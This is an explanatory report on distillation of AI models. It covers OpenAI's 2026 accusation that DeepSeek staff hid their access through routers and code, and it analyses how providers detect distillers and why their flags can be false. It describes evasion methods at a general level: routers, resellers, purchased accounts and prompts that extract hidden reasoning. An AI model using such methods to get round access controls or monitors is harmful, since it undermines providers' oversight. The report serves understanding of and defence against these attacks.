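# How OpenAI says DeepSeek evaded its access controls, and how US AI companies defend against distillation

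## Distillation and the rules on access to US models

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large, expensive models. A company can also distill a rival's model, and several US companies accuse Chinese developers of doing so. The best-known accusation concerns DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou. In a letter of 12 February 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had disguised their access to OpenAI's models and written code to collect outputs for training.

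### How a student learns from a teacher

Google researchers devised distillation in 2015 for models that recognize images and speech, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads a technology policy center at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She said that distillation with today's language models often just means prompting one model to produce training data for another.

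Suppose a developer asks a teacher model how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45, and the teacher replies "2 hours 35 minutes". The developer saves this as a training record, with the question as the input and the reply as the desired output. A program does the same with many thousands of other prompts. The developer then runs the student model on each question and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the teacher's reply more probable.

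Language models produce text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and they assign a probability to every possible next token. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the usual quantity to minimize is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token, and the sum runs over the whole answer. If the student gives "35" a probability of 0.2 at the point where the teacher wrote it, that token adds about 1.6 to L. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it adds about 0.1.

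A company that distills its own model can use more than these texts. It can also train the student to match the activity inside the teacher's network and the probabilities the teacher gave to tokens it did not choose. An outsider typically has only the outputs. This contrast comes from *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The Forum says the student's gains depend partly on how many outputs the outsider can collect and how much computing power is available for training. An outsider therefore has a reason to send many requests, and a provider can notice such heavy traffic.

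A distiller gets material from the teacher model for one part of a training process and must still run that process. Someone who stole the teacher's weights would have the whole model at once. Toner put the size of a leading model's weights at several terabytes.

### Answers, reasoning and grades

Final answers, like the reply about the train, are the simplest thing to collect. A developer can target a particular skill by choosing what to ask and how often, as the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) points out in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

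A distiller may also want the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer. For the train, the trace might read "From 14:10 to 16:10 is two hours, and from 16:10 to 16:45 is 35 minutes." A student model trained on traces learns from the intermediate steps, which matters far more for a long proof or a programming task than for a timetable. Companies with reasoning models usually hide the full trace from users. The Frontier Model Forum reports that distillers respond by asking the model to explain its reasoning in the answer, or by submitting their own reasoning for it to correct.

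A distiller can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers, so the student need not copy anything the teacher wrote. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the student answers "2 hours 25 minutes" on one attempt and "2 hours 35 minutes" on another, the teacher might give the wrong answer 0 and the right one 1, or rank them. Those numbers or rankings are the reward signal. Checking a sum doesn't require a powerful model, but CNAS argues that a highly capable grader is needed to judge whether a program still has every feature after being translated into another programming language. If the teacher also explains its grades, the distiller gets more reasoning text.

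In their Reuters report on OpenAI's letter, Seetharaman and Arámburo defined distillation as having an older, more powerful model evaluate a newer model's answers. That is a real use of the technique, but the definition omits the collection of answers and reasoning traces, which is what most other accounts mean by the word. The phrase in OpenAI's letter, "outputs for distillation", is broad enough to cover all of these uses.

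None of this material is suspicious in itself. Businesses request answers in bulk, students ask for worked steps, and AI researchers routinely have one model grade another. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every method on its list has benign uses, and that this makes detection hard.

### When distillation breaks the rules

Most distillation happens with the consent of the teacher model's owner. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions. DeepSeek has openly distilled its own R1 model into smaller ones. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" even in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it accuses three Chinese companies of illicit copying. Academics distill commercial models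 too, and Toner reported that the field largely accepts this as long as they aren't building a commercial competitor.

Using the output of OpenAI's models to build a competing model is a breach of contract. Companies reach these models mainly through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model and receive answers. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with API customers gives them ownership of the output but forbids them to use it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. There are two exceptions: customers may train models that sort or classify data, provided they do not distribute or sell them, and may customize models inside OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The agreement does not define "compete", so a university could argue that its research model is allowed, but DeepSeek could hardly argue that for its general-purpose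 chatbot.

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) banned customers from using the service to train competing models before the dispute with DeepSeek began. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply the same ban to individual users and also prohibit extracting output automatically. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* likewise prohibit customers from using its service to train competing models.

Several other clauses in the API agreement apply to disguised access. Customers may not buy or sell API keys, resell access to their accounts, or get around usage limits, and they are responsible for what their own users do. This responsibility also covers customers that run third-party routers, which pass users' requests on to one or more model providers. If a router's operator holds an OpenAI account under these terms and a user distills OpenAI's models through the router, the operator is responsible for the breach,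 even if that user never agreed to OpenAI's terms.

OpenAI can suspend a customer who breaks the agreement. It can also seek damages for indirect losses such as lost profits, which the contract otherwise mostly excludes. Whether the law offers more than a contract claim is unsettled. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security article in favor of sanctions, treats whether systematically extracted outputs count as trade secrets as a novel question. Charges for unauthorized computer access might fit better where someone used fraudulent credentials, but US prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China.

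US companies use the term "adversarial distillation" for copying that breaks the teacher model's terms of use, usually to build a competing model. CNAS reserves it for unauthorized extraction that benefits a foreign adversary or a developer under an adversary's jurisdiction. Under CNAS's definition, an American start-up that copied ChatGPT's answers for an American product would break its contract but would not commit adversarial distillation.

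OpenAI also restricts access by location, prohibiting customers from using its services, or offering them to others, outside a list of supported countries. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* page listed Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company may block accounts used from unlisted countries, and it blocks customers who use a payment method from one.

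Anthropic also restricts access based on ownership. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company extended its ban to businesses more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever those businesses operate. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore falls under the ban. Anthropic gave several reasons, mostly to do with national security, including that such companies could use its models to advance their own through distillation.

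The two kinds of rule require different evidence. If DeepSeek staff used OpenAI's API directly from Hangzhou, they would break the location rule whatever they did with the answers, so a provider would only need to prove who and where they were. To prove a breach of the ban on competing models, the provider must also connect the answers to a training run on computers it doesn't control.

### What an API request reveals

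A program that calls an API sends its prompt together with a key, a secret string that identifies an account. The account is linked to an email address, a billing address and a payment method. The request also comes from a network address, or IP address, which gives a rough location and often indicates whether the sender is on a corporate network, a home connection or an anonymizing service. It includes metadata, technical information such as the time of the request and the model it asks for. The provider also has the text of both the prompt and the answer, which its own model writes.

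The think tank CNAS lists patterns in requests over days and weeks that may point to distillation: high volume, the same template recurring across many accounts, and a switch to a new model as soon as it comes out. CNAS judges that a developer serving its own model through its own API has "near-total visibility" into this behavior.

Providers can see less when requests come through an intermediary. A request sent through a router can carry the router's key and network address, so the provider can identify the router but not the user. The prompt still has to arrive in readable form for the model to answer it. When a cloud company hosts the model, the developer may not see the prompts or answers either. Requests to Claude through Amazon's cloud service, for example, go to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their prompts or the model's answers with the model's developer. If a distiller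 spreads requests over several such hosts, each host sees only some of them.

### The first suspicions about DeepSeek

In the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, notified OpenAI. This account comes from anonymous sources familiar with the matter, cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Improperly Obtained OpenAI Data* (2025). They said the activity could violate OpenAI's terms or indicate that the group had acted to get around limits on how much data it could obtain. According to The Decoder, Microsoft and OpenAI investigated and then blocked the accounts on suspicion of unauthorized distillation.

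The public did not know about this when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, in January 2025. DeepSeek said R1 rivaled or beat leading US models on a range of tests at a fraction of the cost. On 27 January, technology stocks with ties to AI lost almost $1 trillion in value. The next day David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but he did not describe the evidence.

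OpenAI made its own, more careful claim on 29 January. It told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation, which it suspected came from DeepSeek, according to the news agency Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025). OpenAI made a weaker claim in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". The company also confirmed that it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had revoked the accounts behind them. It declined to give details of its evidence against DeepSeek when Nolan asked for them in reporting *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (2025).

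The public record in January 2025 contained a suspicious flow of data, a tentative link between some accounts and DeepSeek, and the closure of accounts. It did not include the volume of data, the prompts, or any evidence linking the answers to R1, whose training data remain in dispute. The obvious teacher for R1 would have been o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, but OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning traces from users. Nolan noted that o1's visible step-by-step answers might have been enough to help train a rival, and that OpenAI could find it hard to prove what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data. OpenAI began raising its concerns privately soon after R1's release, according to the Taipei Times (2026). A year later it took them to Congress, this time with specific claims about what DeepSeek's employees had done.

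## How OpenAI says DeepSeek staff hid their access

OpenAI addressed its letter of 12 February 2026 to the House China committee, a select committee on US competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Its title refers to "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", according to a footnote in testimony that the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood gave the same committee in April. OpenAI told the committee it was providing "an updated assessment" of DeepSeek's "evolving distillation tactics", according to TelecomLive's *Sam Altman’s OpenAI accuses Chinese DeepSeek of copying AI models*. OpenAI expected DeepSeek to release a more powerful model around Lunar New Year, five days after the date of the letter. It also argued in the letter that chips, power generation and data centers will determine which countries can build leading AI systems.

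### How the letter became public

The public learned of the letter from Bloomberg and Reuters, which reported on it the day OpenAI sent it. Both said their journalists had seen the letter, but neither explained how they got access, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's story is more detailed, and other outlets reprinted it, including Deccan Chronicle, as *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, and the Taipei Times, two days later. The Reuters story, by Seetharaman and Arámburo, is shorter but quotes OpenAI's two main sentences about DeepSeek employees in full. Bloomberg also posted a copy of the letter on its document server, and Toner linked to that copy in her Senate testimony.

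Some retellings of the memo were less precise. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, published a brief the next day. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) says that OpenAI "publicly released" the memo, which is hard to reconcile with two news agencies describing a document they had seen and OpenAI would not discuss. The brief also says that OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed in early 2025 that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT. OpenAI's public statements at the time were more tentative.

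Semafor's two-paragraph newsletter item of 16 February, *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026), reports that OpenAI told Congress DeepSeek had used unauthorized distillation to boost its models. It doesn't describe how OpenAI detected this. Its only example of US companies strengthening their defenses is a cease-and-desist demand from Disney to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Disney accused ByteDance of training an AI model on its copyrighted characters. This copyright dispute doesn't show how an AI company might stop a rival from collecting its model's answers.

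### The two claims about DeepSeek employees

OpenAI wrote that it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing methods to circumvent" its access restrictions and to reach models through "obfuscated third-party routers and other ways that mask their source".

OpenAI's wording is unclear in several places. An account "associated with" an employee might be one the employee opened under their own name, or one OpenAI linked to them through a payment card or network address. OpenAI did not say whether the employees were acting on the company's instructions. The phrase "developing methods" does not indicate how often the methods worked or how much anyone obtained with them. "Obfuscated" has no fixed technical meaning here, and could describe a router that conceals its customers from OpenAI or one that poses as an ordinary customer so that OpenAI does not recognize it as a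 router. Bloomberg's paraphrase, in a story in the Deccan Chronicle, is more cautious than the quoted sentence, with an internal review that "suggests" the accounts "sought to" get around OpenAI's guardrails.

People in China also have ordinary reasons to mask their access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, so a programmer in Hangzhou who wants ChatGPT's help with a bug has as much reason to hide their location as someone gathering training data. CNAS describes a broad market of Chinese developers and researchers who pay intermediaries for US models they cannot reach directly, and it found one seller of access to Claude with more than 50,000 transactions. OpenAI's first claim, if true, therefore establishes a breach of its location rule but not distillation.

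OpenAI's second claim was that "we also know" DeepSeek employees had developed code to access US AI models and "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways". This accusation is more serious than the first, and OpenAI stated it with more confidence, but how it could know is less obvious. A provider can often infer from the speed and regularity of requests that a program is sending them, but it can't see the program, which runs on someone else's computer. To know what the code was for, OpenAI would need further evidence, such as prompts that make little sense except as a way to produce training data, a copy of the code, or a tip from someone who had seen it. OpenAI also referred to "U.S. AI models" in general, although it can't watch the traffic that reaches its competitors. It may have had information from them, but it did not say so.

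Obtaining outputs in a "programmatic" way is not incriminating in itself, because every API customer obtains outputs with code. However, OpenAI's terms for individual users forbid automatic extraction from the ChatGPT website or app. It is unclear from the sentence which channel DeepSeek employees used.

OpenAI had made a different accusation to the same committee ten months earlier. In a letter that the committee quoted in April 2025, an unnamed OpenAI executive wrote that DeepSeek employees "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs", according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*. Guardrails limit what a model will produce, whereas the 2026 letter is mostly about how DeepSeek employees got around access restrictions, which limit who can use it. Bloomberg's paraphrase of the 2026 letter calls the access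 restrictions "guardrails", which makes the two accusations look more alike than they are.

The 2025 accusation was more specific in some ways. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek had also used OpenAI's models to grade responses, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2025). The Israeli business site CTech reported that OpenAI referred to observations of the R1 model. US industry leaders who met the committee said there was evidence that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts with leading US AI companies.

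### What a router hides and what it cannot

A commercial router may forward a customer's question using its own API key and network address. OpenAI's records then show the router as the customer, and the question appears among the router's other requests.

The router's operator usually knows who sent each request. CNAS points out that the operator isn't obliged to share this with the model's provider and has little commercial reason to, since it earns money by handling as many requests as possible. Routers can also split a customer's requests among several companies. If a distiller sent 90,000 questions through a router that divided them evenly among three companies hosting the same model, each company would count 30,000 and would need the others' counts to find the total.

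An unauthorized reseller sells access that the provider has forbidden it to sell and hides its customers as part of the service, whereas a commercial router is generally an open business with its own accounts. CNAS reports that resellers may use purchased credentials and send traffic through servers in several countries, and that one openly lists the cost of account bans among its operating expenses.

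| What the provider can examine | Direct request | Request through a commercial router | Request through an unauthorized reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | The user's | Often the router's | The reseller's, or those on a purchased account |
| Network address | Usually the user's | Often the router's | That of a server the reseller uses |
| Text of the prompt and answer | Visible | Visible | Visible |
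| Volume, repetition and timing | Visible for that user | Visible, but mixed with other users' requests | Visible, but mixed with other users' requests and spread over many accounts |

An intermediary cannot hide the text of the requests from the provider. If someone generates thousands of questions from one template, the questions resemble each other whichever accounts they come from. The provider's logs also record when each request arrived, so the provider can still find traffic that runs evenly through the night or switches to a new model within hours of its release.

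CNAS warns that resellers carry a distiller's requests alongside ordinary ones for coding help or translation, and that the mixture can be impossible to tell reliably from normal use. Even a provider that recognizes a set of prompts as training material may not be able to trace them to a larger campaign, let alone to a company. OpenAI's letter alleges both that someone was collecting outputs for distillation and that they worked for DeepSeek. The prompts might be good evidence for the first claim, but routers obscure the account and network records that would normally support the second.

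### Why routers and automation prove little alone

Many lawful customers use routers. According to CNAS, app developers usually use them to reach many companies' models through a single connection, send each question to the cheapest or best model for it, and keep their apps running when one provider has an outage. An insurer might use a router to sort each day's claims overnight, and OpenAI would then see thousands of nearly identical prompts arriving on a schedule from an account that did not belong to the insurer. A firm that tests AI models would show another of the supposed warning signs, because it has good reason to switch to a new model on the day it comes out.

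Resellers are a different case because OpenAI's terms forbid reselling access, but not all of their customers are distillers. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. According to CNAS, customers used that service to make fake sexual images of people without their consent. Other resellers' customers may be ordinary users, such as a student in Shanghai who wants help with an essay.

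A provider that treated any one of these signs as proof would therefore block many paying customers. Toner similarly warned the Senate that many of the ways to clamp down on distillation would probably catch legitimate activity too. But hidden identity, prompts designed to produce training material and a traceable connection to an AI developer would together make a strong case. OpenAI's two sentences imply such a case, but the letter does not set it out.

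### What OpenAI wrote about other actors

Several of the letter's best-known claims are not specifically about DeepSeek. OpenAI wrote that most of the distillation activity it had seen on its platform came from China, and some from Russia. What OpenAI detected may not match what took place, because both countries are outside its supported territories and accounts linked to them attract attention for that reason alone. A California start-up that trained on ChatGPT's answers would not need to hide its location. Google's threat researchers, who published a report the same day, described extraction attempts by "private sector entities all over the world", as quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

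OpenAI also wrote that Chinese model developers and university labs were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for creating competing models through distillation. Here OpenAI was judging how useful the outputs would be, without saying that the labs had trained competing models on them. The claim is harder to assess for university labs, because academics often distill commercial models for research. OpenAI acknowledged in the letter that distillation has legitimate uses, but objected to "imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities".

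The claim about "unauthorized resellers of OpenAI's services" is also a general one. OpenAI described networks of resellers that help Chinese companies evade its controls. FDD's brief says DeepSeek itself relied on them. DeepSeek may have done so, but OpenAI's description of the resellers is not a further accusation against the company. The brief also mentions possible efforts to override ChatGPT's safety features on chemical and biological weapons. Bloomberg instead reported that safeguards often disappear when one developer copies another's capabilities, which makes the copy easier to misuse in fields like biology and chemistry. That risk exists in the finished copy even if nobody asked ChatGPT about weapons.

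OpenAI also wrote that Chinese actors had moved from extracting reasoning traces to running multi-stage data pipelines. In such a pipeline, a developer might use the teacher model to write new problems, solve them, discard faulty or duplicate solutions, and grade the student model's attempts. CNAS describes a similar change, but says the newer uses have added to the extraction of traces rather than replaced it. The change would make a provider's job harder, because a request for a model's hidden reasoning is unusual, while a request to remove duplicates from a list looks like ordinary office work. CNAS notes that OpenAI called the whole arrangement a "maturing ecosystem", meaning that the intermediaries and techniques had become more established.

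OpenAI's broadest complaint in the letter was that Chinese language models are "actively cutting corners" on safe training and deployment. It also pointed out that DeepSeek's chatbot had censored answers about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. Neither point is evidence of distillation, because a company could censor its chatbot and test it badly even if it had trained it entirely on its own data.

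### What the letter leaves out

OpenAI did not tell the committee how many accounts it had connected to DeepSeek employees, how many requests those accounts sent, how much text they received, or when the activity took place. It could have been a handful of engineers over a few weeks or a large operation that ran for most of 2025. Only a large operation would probably matter much to a company training a leading model.

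OpenAI also gave no technical evidence, which matters more because of what it alleges. If DeepSeek employees disguised where their requests came from, OpenAI must have had some way to identify them despite the disguise. Someone might have once used a company email address or logged in without the router, but OpenAI named no such clue. Anthropic, which accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies the same month, at least listed the kinds of evidence behind its attributions: matching network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies.

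OpenAI had a fair reason to withhold some of this, because a detailed account of how it caught people would help others evade detection. That reason applies more to the clues it used than to the totals. Anthropic published counts of accounts and exchanges, which reveal little about how it arrived at them.

The sentence about code gives a purpose, "for distillation", but does not identify any DeepSeek model that resulted. Bloomberg's opening paragraph reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting results to train the next generation of R1. Even on that reading, DeepSeek had not yet released the model, so no outsider could test it for signs of copying. Mahmood later told the committee, as a matter of fact, that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create the original R1. He then mentioned a DeepSeek paper that describes using external data to improve it. That data could include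 OpenAI's outputs, but the phrase "external data" alone does not show that it did.

The accusation is still plausible. OpenAI can see its own traffic, it had been investigating DeepSeek with Microsoft for about a year, and a false statement to Congress would carry serious risks. But the letter offers little that anyone else could check, so believing it mostly means trusting OpenAI.

### How DeepSeek and Congress responded, and what OpenAI stood to gain

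Neither DeepSeek nor its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, immediately responded to Reuters when the accusation first appeared, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported. Bloomberg got no immediate response from DeepSeek or the Chinese embassy in Washington. Such silence is common on the day of a news story and is little evidence of whether the accusation is true, but it left OpenAI's version as the only one in print.

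John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, treated the matter as settled. "This is part of the CCP’s playbook: steal, copy, and kill," he said that day, referring to the Chinese Communist Party. He added that Chinese companies would keep exploiting US models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". His claim about how DeepSeek built its existing models goes well beyond OpenAI's two sentences about access and code.

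In April 2025, Moolenaar's committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), which found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. The finding drew partly on what OpenAI had told the committee, so it does not independently confirm OpenAI's 2026 letter. In November 2026, Moolenaar went further in a joint report he co-led (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), which concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

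OpenAI had a commercial interest in accusing DeepSeek. DeepSeek gives away models that compete with products OpenAI charges for, and OpenAI has to earn back billions of dollars of spending on infrastructure. Bloomberg called distillation a potential business threat to OpenAI and Anthropic for that reason. OpenAI also used the letter to promote itself more directly. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, the letter reported that ChatGPT was growing by about ten percent a month and warned that China was adding new electricity capacity ten times as fast as the United States. OpenAI wants the government to support data centers and power plants, so it benefits if Congress believes DeepSeek is stealing from it.

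Critics saw irony in the complaint because OpenAI is defending itself in US lawsuits that accuse it of training on copyrighted work without permission. CyberScoop noted this about the 2025 accusation, and Just Security treats hypocrisy as an objection that supporters of sanctions have to answer. The objection affects how much sympathy OpenAI deserves, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek employees used disguised routers.

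OpenAI told the committee in its letter that distillation had continued and become more sophisticated despite its efforts to remove the people responsible. Bloomberg took this to mean that those efforts had failed to eliminate the problem. This was awkward to admit, and a company concerned only with its reputation probably would not have volunteered it, but the admission was more useful to OpenAI because it was also asking the government for help.

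## How OpenAI detects and blocks distillation

OpenAI told the House China committee that it uses rules of thumb, classifiers and manual review to look for distillers. It also trains its models not to reveal their reasoning traces, monitors live traffic for users who ask a model to rank answers, and bans accounts. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, gives a fuller account of the checks on individual requests and the search for coordinated campaigns, and includes some test results. In July, between the two publications, a campaign against OpenAI's models had tested several of these defenses.

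### Rules, classifiers and human reviewers

A rule of thumb is a fixed test that someone writes in advance. OpenAI might, for example, flag every account that sends more than 50,000 requests a day from one template. (This threshold is only an illustration, since distillers could stay just below any real limit that a provider published.) Rules take little computing power to run on every account, and when a customer complains, staff can look up which rule the account broke. They catch distillers who are careless or in a hurry, but miss those who spread the same work thinly over many accounts. They also flag legitimate customers, such as an insurer that sorts a day's claims overnight.

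A classifier is a model that sorts traffic into categories, in this case normal use and suspected distillation. Developers train it on examples of both, and it can combine signs that wouldn't justify a ban separately. For example, it could give a high score to an account that sends prompts on every branch of chemistry, shows no sign of a product that uses the answers, and shares a payment card with an account that OpenAI closed last month.

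A classifier's weakness is the examples it learns from. OpenAI can't see what customers do with its models' answers, so it rarely knows for certain which past accounts were distilling. If most of the confirmed cases came from investigations of Chinese companies, the classifier will get good at finding similar accounts but may overlook a start-up in Texas doing the same thing. It will also tend to miss methods that didn't exist when OpenAI collected the examples.

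Human reviewers can consider context that rules and classifiers don't. A reviewer can read the prompts, look up the company behind an account and ask the customer what the project is for. That might clear a university group whose odd-looking questions are part of a published test. But human review is slow, and a reviewer who suspects distillation still can't see the training run that would prove it.

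Toner told the Senate that the leading US companies' layered monitoring for all kinds of misuse has had "mixed success". She said companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. For distillation, that balance depends heavily on how rare distillers are.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 1,000 of them are distilling. Its classifier flags 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That is 950 distillers and 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate accounts. Of the 10,940 flagged accounts, only about 9% are distilling.

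The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

P = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

where r is the share of accounts that distill, s is the share of distillers that the test catches, and f is the share of legitimate accounts that it wrongly flags. When r is very small, the false alarms swamp the true ones even if f is small too. With 100 distillers in the million instead of 1,000, the same classifier would be right about fewer than one flag in a hundred.

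Reviewing all 10,940 flagged accounts by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take 2,735 hours, or a week's work for 68 people. Banning them all without review would cut off nearly 10,000 paying customers to stop 950 distillers.

A provider can make its flags much more accurate by requiring two different tests to agree. If the second test is as good as the first and its errors are independent, the two together catch about 902 distillers (95% of 95% of 1,000) and wrongly flag about 100 legitimate accounts (1% of 1% of 999,000). That makes 90% of the flags correct, but the provider misses about 98 distillers instead of 50.

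Tests are rarely fully independent, because the habits that cause one test to flag a legitimate customer often cause another to do the same. The insurer's overnight job has high volume, repetitive prompts and regular timing, so separate tests for each could all flag it. If the second test wrongly flags 20% of the legitimate accounts already flagged by the first, instead of 1%, then both tests flag 1,998 legitimate accounts and 902 distillers, so only 31% of the accounts flagged by both are distillers.

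The overlap shrinks when the tests use different kinds of evidence, such as the text of prompts and the payment records behind the accounts. Even then, both tests can wrongly flag the same user. For example, a university department building a difficult exam for AI models may send thousands of strange questions from 30 accounts on one credit card.

OpenAI's November post doesn't include the rate at which it wrongly blocks legitimate requests, while Anthropic put its own rate below 0.1%, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news article about the post. Anthropic's figure is for requests, so it can't be applied directly to accounts. But if a provider wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate accounts in the example above, a single test would produce 999 false alarms, and about half of its flags would be right. Without a figure from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell how many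 honest customers its defenses affect.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI shows users a summary of a model's reasoning and withholds the full trace. The right prompt might still get a model to repeat its full reasoning, so OpenAI trains its models to recognize and refuse such attempts. 日本時事新聞 reports that the training material includes attacks that worked in the past. OpenAI also trains the models to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation, such as a student asking why a proof works.

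OpenAI backs up this training with two kinds of classifier. One checks incoming requests for attempts to extract reasoning. The other checks both the visible answer and the values that the model passes to outside tools, such as a customer's database, because reasoning could leak through those values without appearing in the answer.

A distiller can still collect the answers despite these measures. The benefit to OpenAI of hiding the traces therefore depends on how much more a student model learns from a full trace than from the answer and summary that every user can see.

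In an experiment, OpenAI had a powerful teacher model, of the same class as its GPT-6 Astra, carry out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It then trained one copy of a student model on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and another copy on the full traces. Both students took two cybersecurity tests before and after a light round of reinforcement learning. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as web browsers. OpenAI also varied how much reasoning the students could do during the tests, up to about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count.

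| Test and condition | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, largest reasoning budget | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, largest reasoning budget | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, budget of about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, largest reasoning budget | 1.5% | 13.3% |
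| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning, largest reasoning budget | 30.6% | 38.4% |

When allowed to reason at length, the student trained on full traces did better on both tests. OpenAI concluded that protecting traces limits how much capability a distiller can transfer, and that a large collection of traces from authorized work can teach skills beyond that work. The teacher had done defensive tasks, while ExploitBench tests a skill that attackers use.

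The results also show the limits of hiding traces. On SEC-bench Pro, the light reinforcement learning raised the summary-trained student's score from 1.5% to 30.6%, more than twice what training on full traces had achieved without reinforcement learning. A developer with its own computing power and a supply of problems with checkable answers could therefore make up for much of what it loses by not having full traces. With a small reasoning budget, the summary-trained student even outscored the trace-trained one on ExploitBench, possibly because a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length and uses up the budget. OpenAI used one student model and one training procedure, and says it will test others.

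### Watching for grading

A distiller who uses OpenAI's model as a grader doesn't need its reasoning trace, which is why OpenAI monitors ranking behavior live, as it described in the letter. Grading for reinforcement learning leaves a recognizable pattern. If a student model attempts 10,000 problems eight times each, the distiller needs 80,000 grades and sends each problem to the grader eight times with different attempted solutions.

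Fast detection matters more when a student model is trained on grades from the provider's model than when it is trained on collected answers. The student uses the grades during training, so the provider can interrupt the run by cutting off access partway through, but if it notices a week later, it can only prevent the next run.

However, a company testing its customer-service chatbot produces much the same pattern. It generates several possible replies to one customer question and asks a stronger model to choose the best. The difference is in how the scores are used afterward, on the API customer's computers.

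OpenAI has since made its rules on grading more explicit. Its API agreement of May 2025 banned the use of output to develop competing models, which left some room to argue about whether a bare score counts. According to 日本時事新聞, the version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November forbids customers to use OpenAI's models or their output for writing training data or problems, or for grading, ranking or selecting data, if the purpose is to build a model that replaces OpenAI's. It also forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning. Both bans cover people who do the work for someone else or don't train a model themselves, such as a contractor who collects data for an AI developer. The clearer wording gives OpenAI firmer grounds for closing an account once it has detected grading, though it doesn't make grading easier to detect.

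### Banning accounts

When OpenAI decides that a group of accounts is breaking its rules, it closes the whole group. It finds such groups by comparing features of the requests and the accounts, much as Anthropic looks for shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Closing the whole group makes sense because a distiller with 500 accounts loses almost nothing when only one is closed.

OpenAI says it now bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the number rose sharply in the summer of 2026. The rise could mean that OpenAI is catching a larger share of distillers, that there are more distillers, or that each one is using more accounts. It could also include more wrongful bans. If OpenAI banned 10,000 accounts a week based only on the test in the example above, about 9,100 of them would belong to legitimate customers. OpenAI's investigations of linked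 accounts are presumably far more accurate, but it hasn't published figures that would confirm this.

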